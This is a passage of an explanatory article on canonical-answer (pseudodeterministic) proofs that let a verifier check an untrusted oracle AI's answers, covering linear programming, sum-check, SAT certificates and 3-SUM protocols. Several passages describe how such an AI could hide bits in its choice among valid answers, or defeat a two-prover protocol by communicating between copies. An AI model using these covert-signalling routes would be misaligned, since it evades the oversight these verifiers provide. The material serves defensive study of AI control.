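The AI could prove this position by position, as in the general recipe. It would certify the best value of c·x, then certify the largest x₁ among solutions with that value, then the largest x₂ among those that remain, and so on through n + 1 linear programs. Goemans and colleagues found a way to do it with one. They change the objective to

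c·x + εx₁ + ε²x₂ + … + εⁿxₙ, with ε = 2^(−3L−2).

The extra terms are a bonus for large coordinates, and each coordinate's bonus is tiny compared with the one before. The problem's data are all whole numbers. L measures the problem's size and equals the number of limits plus the number of variables, plus the base-2 logarithms of the largest entry in b, the largest entry in c and the largest determinant of any square block of A.

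The bonus must be large enough to break every tie, but small enough that a solution that was worse without it never wins. We compare corners of the feasible region because a linear program that has an optimum has one at a corner. The coordinates of any corner can be written as fractions with a common denominator, where the numerators and denominator are whole numbers below 2^L.

The values of c·x at the corners are fractions, and any two different values are more than 2^(−2L) apart. The bonus terms can shift the comparison by at most about 2^L × ε, which is 2^(−2L−2), or a quarter of that bound, so the better corner remains better.

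If the corners tie, let i be the first coordinate where they differ. That coordinate gives the corner with the larger xᵢ an advantage of more than εⁱ × 2^(−2L). The later coordinates can reduce this advantage by at most about εⁱ × 2^L × ε, which is again only a quarter as much. So the lexicographically greater corner has the higher value, and the new problem has a single optimum.

In the example there is one limit and there are two variables, and all the logarithms are zero, so L = 3 and ε = 2^(−11) = 1/2048. The new objective is (1 + ε)x₁ + (1 + ε²)x₂. It equals 1 + ε at (1, 0) and 1 + ε² at (0, 1), and points on the segment between them give values between these two. The dual price must now be at least 1 + ε and at least 1 + ε², so its smallest value is 1 + ε. This equals the objective at (1, 0) and so certifies that answer. An AI that offers (0, 1) would need a price of 1 + ε², which is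 infeasible because it is below 1 + ε, so the verifier would output ⊥.

This rule needs the set of optimal solutions to be bounded. If x₁ can grow without limit while c·x stays the same, there is no greatest x₁ and so no canonical answer, although many valid answers exist. Adding an upper limit on each variable avoids the problem.

### How much cheaper is checking than solving?

The first version of *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) gives a verifier that takes O(d²) time for a program with at most d variables and limits. The fastest solver known at the time took about d^ω time, where ω is the smallest exponent for which two d × d tables of numbers can be multiplied in about d^ω steps. The paper uses ω ≈ 2.37. With d = 10,000, solving therefore takes about 30 times as long as checking, ignoring constant factors. A verifier could hardly do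 better than d² time, because the table A alone can have d² entries to read.

The figure of 2.37 is out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*, a further OpenAI result showed that the exponent is exactly 2.25. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Zhao Song on solving linear programs in matrix multiplication time. Such a method would now take about d^2.25 steps, which at d = 10,000 reduces the verifier's advantage from a factor of 30 to a factor of 10.

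The new algorithm will not speed up practical solvers. Pass calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. The lower bound is good for verification, since with an exponent of 2, checking would have had almost no advantage over a solver that runs in matrix multiplication time.

### Does the count of operations hide the length of the numbers?

A count of d² operations treats every addition or multiplication as one step, however many digits the numbers have. Some analyses, such as *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026), bound the number of operations and the size of the numbers separately. The distinction matters here because the smallest bonus, εⁿ, has n(3L + 2) binary places.

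Suppose a program has 1,000 variables, each between 0 and 1, and the goal is to maximise x₁. There are 1,000 limits, so L is 2,000 and εⁿ has about six million binary places, which would fill 750 kilobytes if written out in full. εⁿ is easy to abbreviate because it is a power of two, but the dual prices combine many such terms and in general can't be abbreviated this way.

Goemans and colleagues account for precision by stating that the verifier needs O(n² log(1/δ)) computation, where δ is the accuracy of the calculation. They say an accuracy of 2^(−O(L)) is enough to pick out the single optimum, because the values of any two corners differ by at least that much. This does not fit their own proof, in which the values of tied corners that first differ at coordinate i may be separated by only about εⁱ × 2^(−2L).

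The gap is that small in the 1,000-variable program. The canonical answer sets every variable to 1. Changing only the last variable to 0 leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers the new objective by exactly εⁿ, or 2^(−6,002,000). A verifier that ignored differences below 2^(−10L), which is 2^(−20,000), could enforce only the first three variables, because ε³ is 2^(−18,006) and ε⁴ is 2^(−24,008). The AI could choose 0 or 1 for each of the other 997 variables and so send 997 bits.

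To prevent this, the verifier must be accurate enough that log(1/δ) rises to about 3nL, which raises its running time to the order of n³L. Someone who would accept any optimal solution could solve the original program with accuracy of order L, in roughly n^2.37 × L time. By this count, checking the canonical answer takes longer than finding an optimal solution without the AI.

Goemans and colleagues do not discuss it, but the verifier can avoid the long numbers by treating ε as a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive quantity. It then stores each dual price as a list of n + 1 ordinary numbers, the coefficients of 1, ε, ε² and so on, and compares two lists at the first place where they differ. In the two-variable example, 1 + ε becomes (1, 1, 0) and 1 + ε² becomes (1, 0, 1), so 1 + ε is larger. All the numbers then have a length of order L.

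The dual prices now form a table of about d² numbers, and checking them against the limits means multiplying that table by Aᵀ. Doing this directly would take about as long as solving the program. But the AI can also send the product, and the verifier can test it with Rūsiņš Freivalds's method, which multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and checks whether the results agree. Each test takes O(d²) operations, and a few dozen tests make the chance of missing an error negligible. This restores the d² count with numbers of reasonable length, but the verifier has to use randomness again.

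## Which problems allow such proofs, and in how many rounds?

Graph isomorphism and linear programming allow canonical-answer proofs because the AI can prove a "no" as well as a "yes". Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a search problem allows such proofs if and only if the AI can do something similar.

### Finding the canonical answer bit by bit

The logical formula "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" has three variables, each either 0 (false) or 1 (true). Five of the eight settings make the formula true: 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the canonical rule is "first in dictionary order", the answer is 011.

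The position-by-position questions that check a canonical answer can also find it, if the replies are honest. In this example, three questions are enough. Does any valid setting start with 0? Yes, so the first bit is 0. Does any start with 00? No, so the second bit is 1. Does any start with 010? No, so the third bit is 1. *Unary negation* (2013) describes the same method for finding the last valid setting instead of the first. The method takes one question per variable, so 1,000 questions are enough for a formula with 1,000 variables, which has about 10³⁰¹ settings.

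As in the van example, an untrusted AI can easily prove a "yes" but may have no short proof of a "no". If the verifier believed the AI without proof, a false "no" to the first question would make the first digit 1, and the verifier would end up with 100.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a search problem has a canonical-answer proof that fits in one written message if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm could find a valid answer by asking yes-or-no questions from the class NP ∩ coNP. These are questions whose correct answer has a short proof, whether it is "yes" or "no". For example, if a factory's planning problem is a linear program, "Can this factory earn at least £1 million?" is such a question, because a production plan proves a "yes" and a set of dual prices proves a "no".

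To see why, suppose first that a written canonical-answer proof exists. The algorithm can ask, "Is the first bit of the canonical answer 1?" The AI's message proves the true reply, whether yes or no, because anyone can run the verifier on the message and check the first bit of its output. No message proves the false reply, because no message makes the verifier output a different answer. The algorithm can find the whole answer by asking about each bit in turn.

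Suppose instead that there is an algorithm that asks only questions of this kind. The AI runs it and sends the verifier every question, with the reply and its proof. The verifier then runs the algorithm too, checking the proof for each question as it comes up. False replies have no proofs, so every run that reaches the end asks the same questions and produces the same answer.

The theorem has one condition, called the promise. Proofs need to exist only for inputs that have a valid answer, and on those inputs the algorithm may ask only questions whose replies can be proved. An input with no valid answer has no canonical answer either, so a question such as "Is the canonical answer's first bit 1?" has no true reply to prove. If the algorithm asked a question without a provable reply, it could receive either reply, and it might then ask different questions and reach a different answer.

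### Proofs with a fixed number of rounds

The same result holds for conversations, with AM in place of NP. AM is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a prover can establish a "yes" in two messages, the verifier's random coin tosses and the prover's reply. Any conversation with a fixed number of rounds can be shortened to this form. coAM is the corresponding class for "no" answers, and graph isomorphism is in both.

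The algorithm's second question may depend on the reply to its first. If the replies are proved by conversation rather than in writing, proving them one after another would take more rounds for longer questions. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by having the AI send the full list of questions and replies at the start and then prove all the replies in parallel. If the list contains a false reply, every reply before the first false one is true, so the algorithm really would have asked the question that was answered falsely, and that question meets the promise. The AI therefore has to prove a false reply to a proper question, and it will almost certainly fail.

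### Why NP-complete problems probably have no such proof

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is finding true/false values for the variables that make a logical formula true, and many scheduling, routing and design problems are also NP-complete. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if any NP-complete problem had a constant-round canonical-answer proof, NP would be contained in coNP/poly and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

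Their proof uses the canonical answer to prove that a formula has no valid setting. Let x and y now stand for whole formulas, each n bits long.

1. The verifier repeats the protocol until its chance of error is tiny. There are at most 2ⁿ formulas of length n, so some single sequence of coin tosses works for all of them. Fixing that sequence in advance turns the conversation into a written proof.
2. The next step is to build a selector, a function g(x, y) that picks one of two formulas. Combine them into the formula "x or y" and find its canonical setting. If that setting makes x true, g picks x, and otherwise it picks y. (Putting each pair in a standard order first ensures that g(x, y) and g(y, x) are the same.) If only one of the two formulas has a valid setting, g must pick that one.
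3. Now hold a tournament among all the formulas of length n that have a valid setting, with g choosing the winner of each match. In any tournament some player loses at least half of its matches. Put that player on a list S, then remove it and everyone who beat it. Repeat this with the players that remain. Their number at least halves each time, so S ends up with at most n formulas. Every other player beats somebody on the list.
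4. To prove that a new formula x has no valid setting, show that x loses to every formula in S. A formula with a valid setting would be on the list or would win at least one match. A formula without one loses every time.

With seven players, for example, somebody loses at least three matches. Removing that player and the three who beat them leaves three players. The next step leaves one, so S ends up with three members. With 1,000-bit formulas there could be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ players, but S would still have at most 1,000 members.

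Given S and the coin tosses, every unsatisfiable formula of length n would therefore have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. The "poly" in coNP/poly refers to such help, called advice, which has polynomial length and depends only on n.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate. "Is there a schedule that meets the deadline?" is on the first level. "Is there a schedule such that, for every combination of machine failures, there is a repair plan that meets the deadline?" is on the third. If the hierarchy collapsed to the third level, questions with more than three alternations could all be restated with three. Most complexity theorists don't believe it collapses, but nobody has ruled it out. A collapse would not necessarily make any of these problems quick to solve.

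The theorem applies to every canonical rule, so replacing "first in dictionary order" with a cleverer rule wouldn't help. A more capable AI wouldn't help either, because the theorem already allows the prover unlimited computing power.

### Would a shorter list of acceptable answers be easier?

A verifier could allow the AI a few acceptable answers instead of one. For written proofs, this probably doesn't work in general. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) surveys results showing that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse even if there were a general way to cut two valid answers to one, or k + 1 to k. It would also collapse if the answers to every NP search problem could be cut to at most n^γ for some fixed γ below 1, where n is the length of the question. With γ = 1/2 and a million-bit question, the limit would be 1,000 answers, which would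 still leave the AI about 10 bits of choice.

The task is easy if the verifier knows how many valid answers there are. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra describe a trick that removes the g earliest answers. The prover must supply g + 1 different valid answers, and only the last in dictionary order counts. If a question is known to have exactly 20 valid answers, the verifier can set g to 19, demand all 20 and release the last. Usually nobody knows the number, and a verifier that demands 20 answers to a question with only 12 will have no answer to release.

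### Using many rounds: the sum-check protocol

The theorem does not rule out conversations whose number of rounds grows with the length of the question. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, with polynomially many rounds, a prover can show that an answer is the first valid one in dictionary order for any problem in NP. The prover uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a weak verifier check a sum that has too many terms for it to add up itself.

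The first step is to turn the formula into arithmetic. "Both x₂ and x₃" becomes x₂x₃, which is 1 when both variables are 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding up the formula's values over all the settings counts the valid ones, so "no valid setting starts this way" becomes "this sum is 0".

In the three-variable example, suppose the AI tries to get the verifier to release 100. It has to prove that no valid setting starts with 0, but 011 is valid. When x₁ is 0, the formula reduces to x₂x₃. The sum over the four settings of x₂ and x₃ is 1, but the AI claims it is 0. All the arithmetic uses remainders on division by a prime, say 101.

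1. The verifier asks for the sum over x₃ alone, written as an expression in x₂. The true expression is x₂, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. To match its claim, the AI needs an expression whose values add up to 0, so it has to send a false one. Suppose it sends the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x₂, say 5. The AI is now committed to the claim that 5x₃, added up over x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1, gives 0. The true sum is 5.
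3. The verifier asks for the expression in x₃. The true one is 5x₃, but again the AI has to send something else, and it sends 0.
4. The verifier picks a random number for x₃, say 7, and works out 5 × 7 = 35 for itself. The AI's expression gives 0, so the verifier outputs ⊥.

The AI avoids detection only if the random number is a point where its false expression equals the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% overall. A real protocol would use an enormous prime, which makes the chance negligible. The prime should also be larger than the number of settings, because otherwise a count that is a multiple of the prime would look like 0. In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) suggest choosing a smaller prime at random instead, which takes less computation.

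Each variable takes one round, and the verifier can check the claims about different positions in parallel, so a formula with 1,000 variables needs about 1,000 rounds. This is manageable for two computers, which would finish in a second if each round took a millisecond.

### Could a very capable AI play the prover?

The harder requirement is the prover's work. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a prover with the power of PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. To send its first honest expression, the prover has to add up the formula's values over nearly all the settings. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, and a machine processing a billion billion of them per second would take 40,000 years.

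A very capable AI might find a much better method for many formulas. But Couillard and colleagues point out that provers for the hardest PSPACE problems cannot avoid exponential time unless P = PSPACE, meaning that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time algorithm. This would be far more surprising than a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy to its third level, because the whole hierarchy would collapse to P. It would also make the AI unnecessary, because the verifier could run the fast algorithm itself.

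So no AI is likely to be able to act as this prover for every formula, but existing software can do it for formulas with enough structure. Couillard and colleagues built a prover on binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that store a formula compactly by merging its repeated parts. They tested it on formulas that also contain "for every" and "there is", and it solved 96 of 172 benchmark problems, compared with 98 for a leading solver. Acting as prover took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams.

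On one family of problems based on a domino-placing game, the largest took 25 seconds to solve. The prover and verifier exchanged about 132 megabytes, and the verifier finished in under a second. A rival tool wrote a conventional proof of about 7.5 gigabytes, which took more than 80 minutes to check. (The rival's checker is written in Python, a slow language, so some of that difference has nothing to do with the protocol.)

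### Particular questions can have short proofs

The collapse theorem implies that no protocol works for every formula unless the hierarchy collapses. But a particular rota or circuit design may have a proof that no earlier one works, and an AI may be able to find that proof.

In the three-variable example, the proof is two lines long. The formula is equivalent to two clauses that must both hold, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or x₃". No valid setting starts with 00, because that violates the first clause, and 010 violates the second. Longer proofs also use a rule called resolution, which derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A chain of such steps that ends in a contradiction shows that no valid setting exists.

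SAT solvers are programs that look for valid settings and can write a proof when there are none. A common format for these proofs is DRAT, which logs the clauses the solver adds and deletes so that a separate program can check each step. To prove an answer canonical, the verifier adds the condition "and comes before this answer" to the question, and the AI supplies a proof that the new question has no solution.

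These proofs can be very large. Couillard and colleagues cite resolution proofs for complex problems that may run to petabytes (thousands of terabytes). *Toward a Formally Verified Optimality Certificate for OGR(29)* (2026) sets out a plan for a moderately large design problem, finding the shortest Golomb ruler with 29 marks. On a Golomb ruler, the distances between marks must all be different. The plan is to look for a ruler of length 757 and to prove that there is none of length 756. A computer can check a proposed ruler in microseconds, but the formula for the nonexistence proof has about 671,000 variables and 115 million clauses.

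Even a proof that 757 is the shortest possible length wouldn't determine a unique ruler. The mirror image of any Golomb ruler has the same distances, so an AI could send one bit by choosing between the two. Enforcing a canonical answer would also require a proof that no ruler of the same length comes earlier in dictionary order.

For optimisation problems, a widely used tool is VeriPB, which checks proofs written as inequalities between sums of variables that are 0 or 1. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes certified optimality as "competition infrastructure", meaning that solver contests already rely on it. Two recent tests give an idea of the cost:

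| Test | Extra solving time to write the proof (median) | Checking time compared with solving time (median) |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) | 19% | 42.94 times |
| *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) | 10.7% | 5.88 times |

At the higher of these rates, a problem that takes 10 minutes to solve would take about seven hours to check. Neither team was trying to make the checker fast. In the second test, VeriPB still checked 712 of the 741 solved problems within its 10-hour limit. Writing proofs also exposed mistakes in existing software. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, wrongly reported nine times that it had found the best solution. For now, a checker like this gives the verifier a reason to believe the answer but doesn't save the verifier any work.

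A valid proof can also fail to settle the original problem if the formula doesn't represent that problem correctly. *The Refutation Gap* describes a case in which researchers left out some redundant candidates to make the search smaller. The DRAT proof showed that the reduced formula had no solution, but not that leaving out those candidates was justified. If the AI prover is untrusted, the verifier should either write the formula itself or also demand a proof that the problem was translated correctly.

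### Checking a huge proof without reading it

An interactive protocol can let the verifier check a result without reading a written proof. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) does this with one prover, but only for proofs from an older solving method, which are much longer than those from modern solvers. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any resolution proof. The prover encodes the proof as polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points.

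Czerner and colleagues tried this on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables. On the larger ones, the verifier was about 1,000 times as fast as a conventional checker. The prover needed about 150 times as long as the solver took to find the proof. If the trend continued, the prover would need to send only about 50 kilobytes to convince a verifier of a one-terabyte proof, though Czerner and colleagues call this extrapolation speculative.

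The protocol has a serious weakness when the prover is an untrusted AI, because it needs either two provers that cannot communicate or one that answers certain queries without remembering earlier ones, and the verifier cannot check either condition. Two copies of an AI on separate machines might be unable to communicate, but the guarantee would then depend on how well people had isolated them. Czerner and colleagues conclude that such protocols can protect against faults but are unsuitable for security. Their software also skips one of the protocol's two tests and trusts the solver to produce correctly formatted output. The protocol does not yet work for DRAT proofs.

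### When canonical answers are easy

Some problems need no prover. For example, an ordinary computer can find the alphabetically first of the shortest routes between two points in a few passes over the map. It first works out the length of the shortest route, say four streets. It then checks the neighbouring points in alphabetical order, moves to the first one that is three streets from the destination, and repeats this step, getting one street closer each time.

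Goldwasser and colleagues use the same idea to prove that every problem in search-NL has a canonical-answer proof. A machine can solve these problems by following guesses, or hints from a prover, with memory for only a few positions in the input. Such a machine can confirm that no shorter route exists because NL, the class of yes-or-no questions for machines of this kind, equals coNL. Most researchers think NP does not equal coNP, but this is unproven.

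The smallest prime above 2¹⁰²⁴ is also easy to find without help from an AI. Primes of that size are on average about 710 apart (the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰²⁴), so a verifier that tests only the odd numbers, in order, should reach a prime after about 355 tests.

Proving that this always works is much harder. Fleming, Grosser and colleagues note in *Total Search Problems in ZPP* (2025) that the best deterministic method with a proven guarantee takes about √N steps to find a prime near N, which is 2⁵¹² steps here. If Cramér's conjecture about the largest gaps between primes is right, the worst gap at this size should be around half a million. A verifier could set a generous limit and refuse in the unlikely event that the search reached it.

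The choice of rule can also decide whether a problem is easy. *The Complexity of Computing Optimal Assignments of Generalized Propositional Formulae* identifies families of constraints for which finding some valid setting is easy but finding the first in dictionary order is NP-hard. In some of these families, setting every variable to 1 always works, so choosing that setting as the canonical answer would avoid the difficult proof that dictionary order would need.

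### How much more can a canonical answer cost?

Several results from 2026 show that a canonical answer can be far harder to produce than an arbitrary one, but most of them involve no prover. Suppose a program has to say whether a long list contains many 1s (at least two-thirds) or few (at most one-third), and either reply is acceptable in between. It can read one random entry and be right at least two-thirds of the time. But on a list that is half 1s, it will say "many" on about half its runs and "few" on the others.

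*Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* studies a version in which two people each hold part of the input, and complexity is measured by the number of bits they exchange. They can give an acceptable reply with about log n bits, but to give the same reply every time they need a number of bits that grows like a power of n. Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism and MA ≠ NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, found an exponential gap of this kind even for a problem that has an efficient, error-free method.

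*Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (Aaronson, Gur and Li, 2026) gives a more extreme example. The input hides a secret string of m bits, and any other m-bit string is a valid answer. With m = 20, a random guess made without reading the input fails only about once in a million times. A program that always gives the same valid answer needs some information about the secret, which is hidden so well that even a quantum computer must read a constant fraction of the input to get it. The paper also shows that for some other problems, such as finding a triangle in a graph, a quantum computer can settle on one answer with little overhead.

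These results are less discouraging for oracle AIs than they look. They count bits exchanged or entries read, not computing time. Their most extreme examples also have answers that are hard to check, whereas a verifier for an oracle AI needs answers it can check. *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* leaves open whether problems with easily checked answers have a similar gap in communication. But for ordinary computing time, Fleming and colleagues note that, under standard assumptions, every search problem that always has an answer, has easily checked answers and has a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast deterministic one, which gives the same answer every time.

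Watson also proves a result about Merlin–Arthur protocols, in which a prover, Merlin, sends one message and a verifier, Arthur, checks it with random coin tosses. When the claim is true, some message must convince Arthur most of the time, but other messages may convince him on half his runs. Watson shows that if Arthur must react consistently to every message, some problems that otherwise need little communication need a lot. But these problems have yes-or-no answers, and the consistency concerns which messages Arthur accepts, so the result doesn't establish how much communication canonical answers from an AI would require.

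Goldwasser and colleagues show that a single message from a prover is enough to make the answer canonical for every search problem that randomised algorithms can both solve and check in polynomial time. The verifier's running time is less than exponential but more than polynomial, and the guarantee holds only for infinitely many question lengths, not all.

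## How much work is left for the verifier?

The sum-check protocol can enforce a canonical answer to any search problem in NP, but its prover might need 40,000 years to run. In a practical protocol, both the prover and the verifier must finish in a reasonable time. Goemans and colleagues limit both times in their definition of a *doubly efficient* pseudodeterministic proof. If the best known method takes T(n) steps on a question of length n, the prover's time must be at most polynomial in T(n), and the verifier's time must be an ever smaller fraction of T(n) as n grows. The number of rounds must stay constant.

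T(n) is the time it takes to find any valid answer, canonical or not, since a slower verifier could do without the AI.

### Five problems with doubly efficient proofs

Goemans and colleagues give such proofs for linear programming and for five problems from fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly which power of n a problem's running time requires. For linear programming, checking is only slightly faster than solving. The table below leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and its last column gives the time to solve each problem without a prover. The figures for 3-SUM and zero-weight triangle come from *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (Majdoddin, 2026), and those for orthogonal vectors and k-clique come from *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The powers 2.75 and 0.75k assume the matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 that Pass achieves.

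| Problem | What to find | Verifier | Prover | Solving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SUM | Three numbers that add up to zero, one from each of three lists of n numbers | n^1.5 | n² | n^1.9945 |
| Hitting set | A set in one collection that shares a member with every set in another (m is the total size of all the sets) | m | m² | m² |
| Zero-weight triangle | Three vertices, all joined, whose edge weights add up to zero, in a graph with n vertices | n^2.75 | n³ | n^2.9945 |
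| Orthogonal vectors | Two strings that never have a 1 in the same place, among n strings of d bits | nd | n²d² | just under n² |
| k-clique | k vertices that are all joined to each other, in a graph with n vertices | n^(⌊k/2⌋+2) | n^k | about n^(0.75k) |

(⌊k/2⌋ means k/2 rounded down.)

The hitting set proof is the simplest. Suppose a repair company has many depots, each stocking certain parts, and many broken machines, each needing any one of several parts. The company wants a depot that can fix every machine, and the canonical answer is the first such depot on its list. The AI names this depot and says which of its parts fixes each machine. For every earlier depot on the list, the AI names one machine that the depot can't fix. The verifier then compares each earlier depot with one machine instead of all of them, so its work grows only in proportion to the length of the lists. The AI sends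 a single message, and the verifier uses no randomness.

The proof for orthogonal vectors does require the verifier to use randomness. One example of the problem is to find two of n employees who never work on the same day in a calendar of d days. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Ryan Williams, 2016) shows how a prover can establish, for every employee at once, how many others never work on the same day as them. The prover sends a polynomial whose values at n agreed points are these n counts. The verifier can calculate the true polynomial's value at any single point in about nd steps, so it checks the prover's polynomial at one random point. A false polynomial almost always fails this test, for the same reason as in the sum-check protocol.

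The verifier then reads all the counts. The first employee with a count above zero is one member of the canonical pair, and the verifier finds the other by comparing that employee with everyone else. With a million employees and 100 days, the verifier needs about 10⁸ steps, while comparing every pair directly takes about 10¹⁴. The AI needs about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many as direct comparison.

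### Proving that no three numbers add up to zero

In 3-SUM, the canonical answer is the triple that comes first by position in the lists. The AI sends a triple (a, b, c) and proves three claims:

1. No number before a in the first list is part of a triple that adds up to zero.
2. No such triple contains a and a number before b.
3. No such triple contains a, b and a number before c.

The verifier can check the last two claims without help. Once it knows a, it can put the third list in a lookup table and try each number before b, which takes about n steps. The first claim may cover almost n³ triples, and the AI proves it with a method that Marco Carmosino and colleagues published in 2016.

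The method uses a prime number p. If three numbers add up to zero, their sum is a multiple of p, because zero is a multiple of every number. A triple whose sum is a nonzero multiple of p is a false positive. The AI sends p and a complete list of the false positives. The verifier checks that the triples on the list are all different and that each is a false positive. It then counts for itself how many triples have a sum that is a multiple of p. If this count equals the length of the list, every such triple is on the list, so no triple adds up to zero.

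Take the lists (4, 7, 10), (2, 5, 9) and (−20, −12, −15). The valid answers are (7, 5, −12), (10, 2, −12) and (10, 5, −15). The canonical one is (7, 5, −12), so the AI has to prove that no valid triple contains 4. If it chooses p = 7, there are two false positives, because 4 + 2 − 20 = −14 and 4 + 9 − 20 = −7 are both nonzero multiples of 7.

To count them without going through all the triples, the verifier turns each list into a polynomial whose exponents are the remainders on division by 7. The number 4 becomes x⁴. The second list has remainders 2, 5 and 2, so it becomes 2x² + x⁵. The third has remainders 1, 2 and 6, so it becomes x + x² + x⁶. Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so the product counts the triples by the sum of their remainders:

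2x⁷ + 2x⁸ + x¹⁰ + x¹¹ + 2x¹² + x¹⁵.

The only exponent here that is a multiple of 7 is 7 itself. Its coefficient is 2, which matches the AI's list.

Suppose the AI tries to get the verifier to release (10, 5, −15) instead. It now has to prove that no valid triple contains 4 or 7. The verifier's count rises to three because it includes (7, 5, −12), but the AI still has only two false positives to list, so the verifier outputs ⊥. A different prime wouldn't help, since the count includes every real solution whatever the prime.

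For long lists, the verifier multiplies the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform, which takes about p log p steps instead of p². A larger prime makes this multiplication slower but leaves fewer false positives to check. The two tasks take about the same time when p is near n^1.5. A suitable prime always exists because a non-zero sum has at most about log n prime factors. The n³ sums therefore have at most n³ log n prime factors between them, so the first n^1.5 primes produce an average of at most n^1.5 log n false positives each. Goemans and colleagues show that the AI can find a good prime in about n² steps by testing random ones.

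The check takes less time when the canonical triple comes early. *On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution*, a 2017 paper, restates the method for lists of different lengths n₁, n₂ and n₃ and gives a verification time of about √(n₁n₂n₃). If a is the hundredth number in its list and the other two lists have a million numbers each, the check takes about 10⁷ steps.

### The saving for a million numbers

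Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier needs about n^1.5 = 10⁹ steps in the worst case when each list has n = 10⁶ numbers. Solving the problem directly takes about n² = 10¹² steps, a thousand times as many.

At this size those factors matter a lot. The billionth prime is about 23 billion, and a fast Fourier transform of that length takes roughly 8 × 10¹¹ steps. If the AI chose a prime that large, the verifier would have almost as much work as the original problem. For typical lists, a prime near one billion works better. Each of the 10¹⁸ triples then has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being a false positive, so there are about a billion false positives, and the transform takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps. The verifier is then about 30 times as fast as the direct method, but it also has to receive about 7.5 gigabytes of false positives.

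A verifier that tosses coins can do much better. Akmal, Chen and colleagues, in *Improved Merlin-Arthur Protocols for Central Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, prove the same kind of non-existence claim with a verifier that takes only about n steps. The AI picks a prime near n², which leaves only about n false positives. Multiplying the polynomials would now take about n² steps, but the verifier needs just three coefficients of the product, those of x⁰, x^p and x^(2p). It can check each one as follows:

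1. The AI sends the coefficient together with others from the product, spaced about n places apart. There are about n of them.
2. The verifier picks a random number w. In each of the original polynomials, it multiplies every coefficient by w raised to the power of that term's exponent.
3. It replaces each exponent by its remainder on division by the spacing. This folds the long polynomials into short ones of about n terms, which it can multiply quickly.
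4. The folded product tells the verifier what the AI's coefficients should add up to when each is weighted by its own power of w. If the total is wrong, the verifier outputs ⊥.

A list with a false coefficient gives the right total for only a tiny fraction of the possible values of w, and the AI has to send the list before it learns w.

The protocol of Akmal and colleagues proves only that no solution exists, which is all that the AI's first claim about a canonical triple requires. It reduces the verifier's work for a million numbers to about 10⁶ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The AI can calculate its coefficients with a transform of length about n², so its work should stay near n².

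The same idea helps with Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of choosing some of n given numbers so that they add up to a target. Splitting the numbers into three groups and listing every sum within each group turns the problem into 3-SUM with lists of length 2^(n/3). A verifier can therefore confirm in about 2^(n/3) steps that no solution exists, while the classical way of solving the problem takes 2^(n/2). For 90 numbers, that is about 10⁹ steps against 3.5 × 10¹³. The canonical answer could be the first valid selection in dictionary order. Confirming it would take at most about five times as long as confirming its slowest non-existence claim, because later claims leave fewer numbers to choose from. This doesn't contradict the collapse theorem, which concerns verifiers that run in polynomial time.

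### When solvers catch up with verifiers

Whether a proof is doubly efficient depends on the best known solver, and several solvers became faster in late 2026. For decades nobody had improved on n² for 3-SUM by more than logarithmic factors, and researchers had come to use its difficulty as a working hypothesis. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), presented an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that takes n^1.9992 steps. Majdoddin lowered the exponent to 1.9945 the same month. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), gave a different algorithm that takes only about five pages to explain.

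The new algorithms hardly reduce the 3-SUM verifier's advantage. For a million numbers, an algorithm that takes n^1.9945 steps is only about 7% faster than one that takes n², even if its constant factors are no worse.

The clique verifier of Goemans and colleagues does less well. For cliques of three vertices it takes n³ steps, as many as trying every set of three. For six vertices it takes n⁵ steps, which is slower than finding the clique by matrix multiplication. That takes about n^4.5 steps, or about n^4.74 with the exponent of 2.37 that was current in 2020. For nine vertices the verifier is faster, with n⁶ steps against n^6.75 for matrix multiplication. Akmal and colleagues have a better protocol, which takes about n² steps for three vertices and n³ for six.

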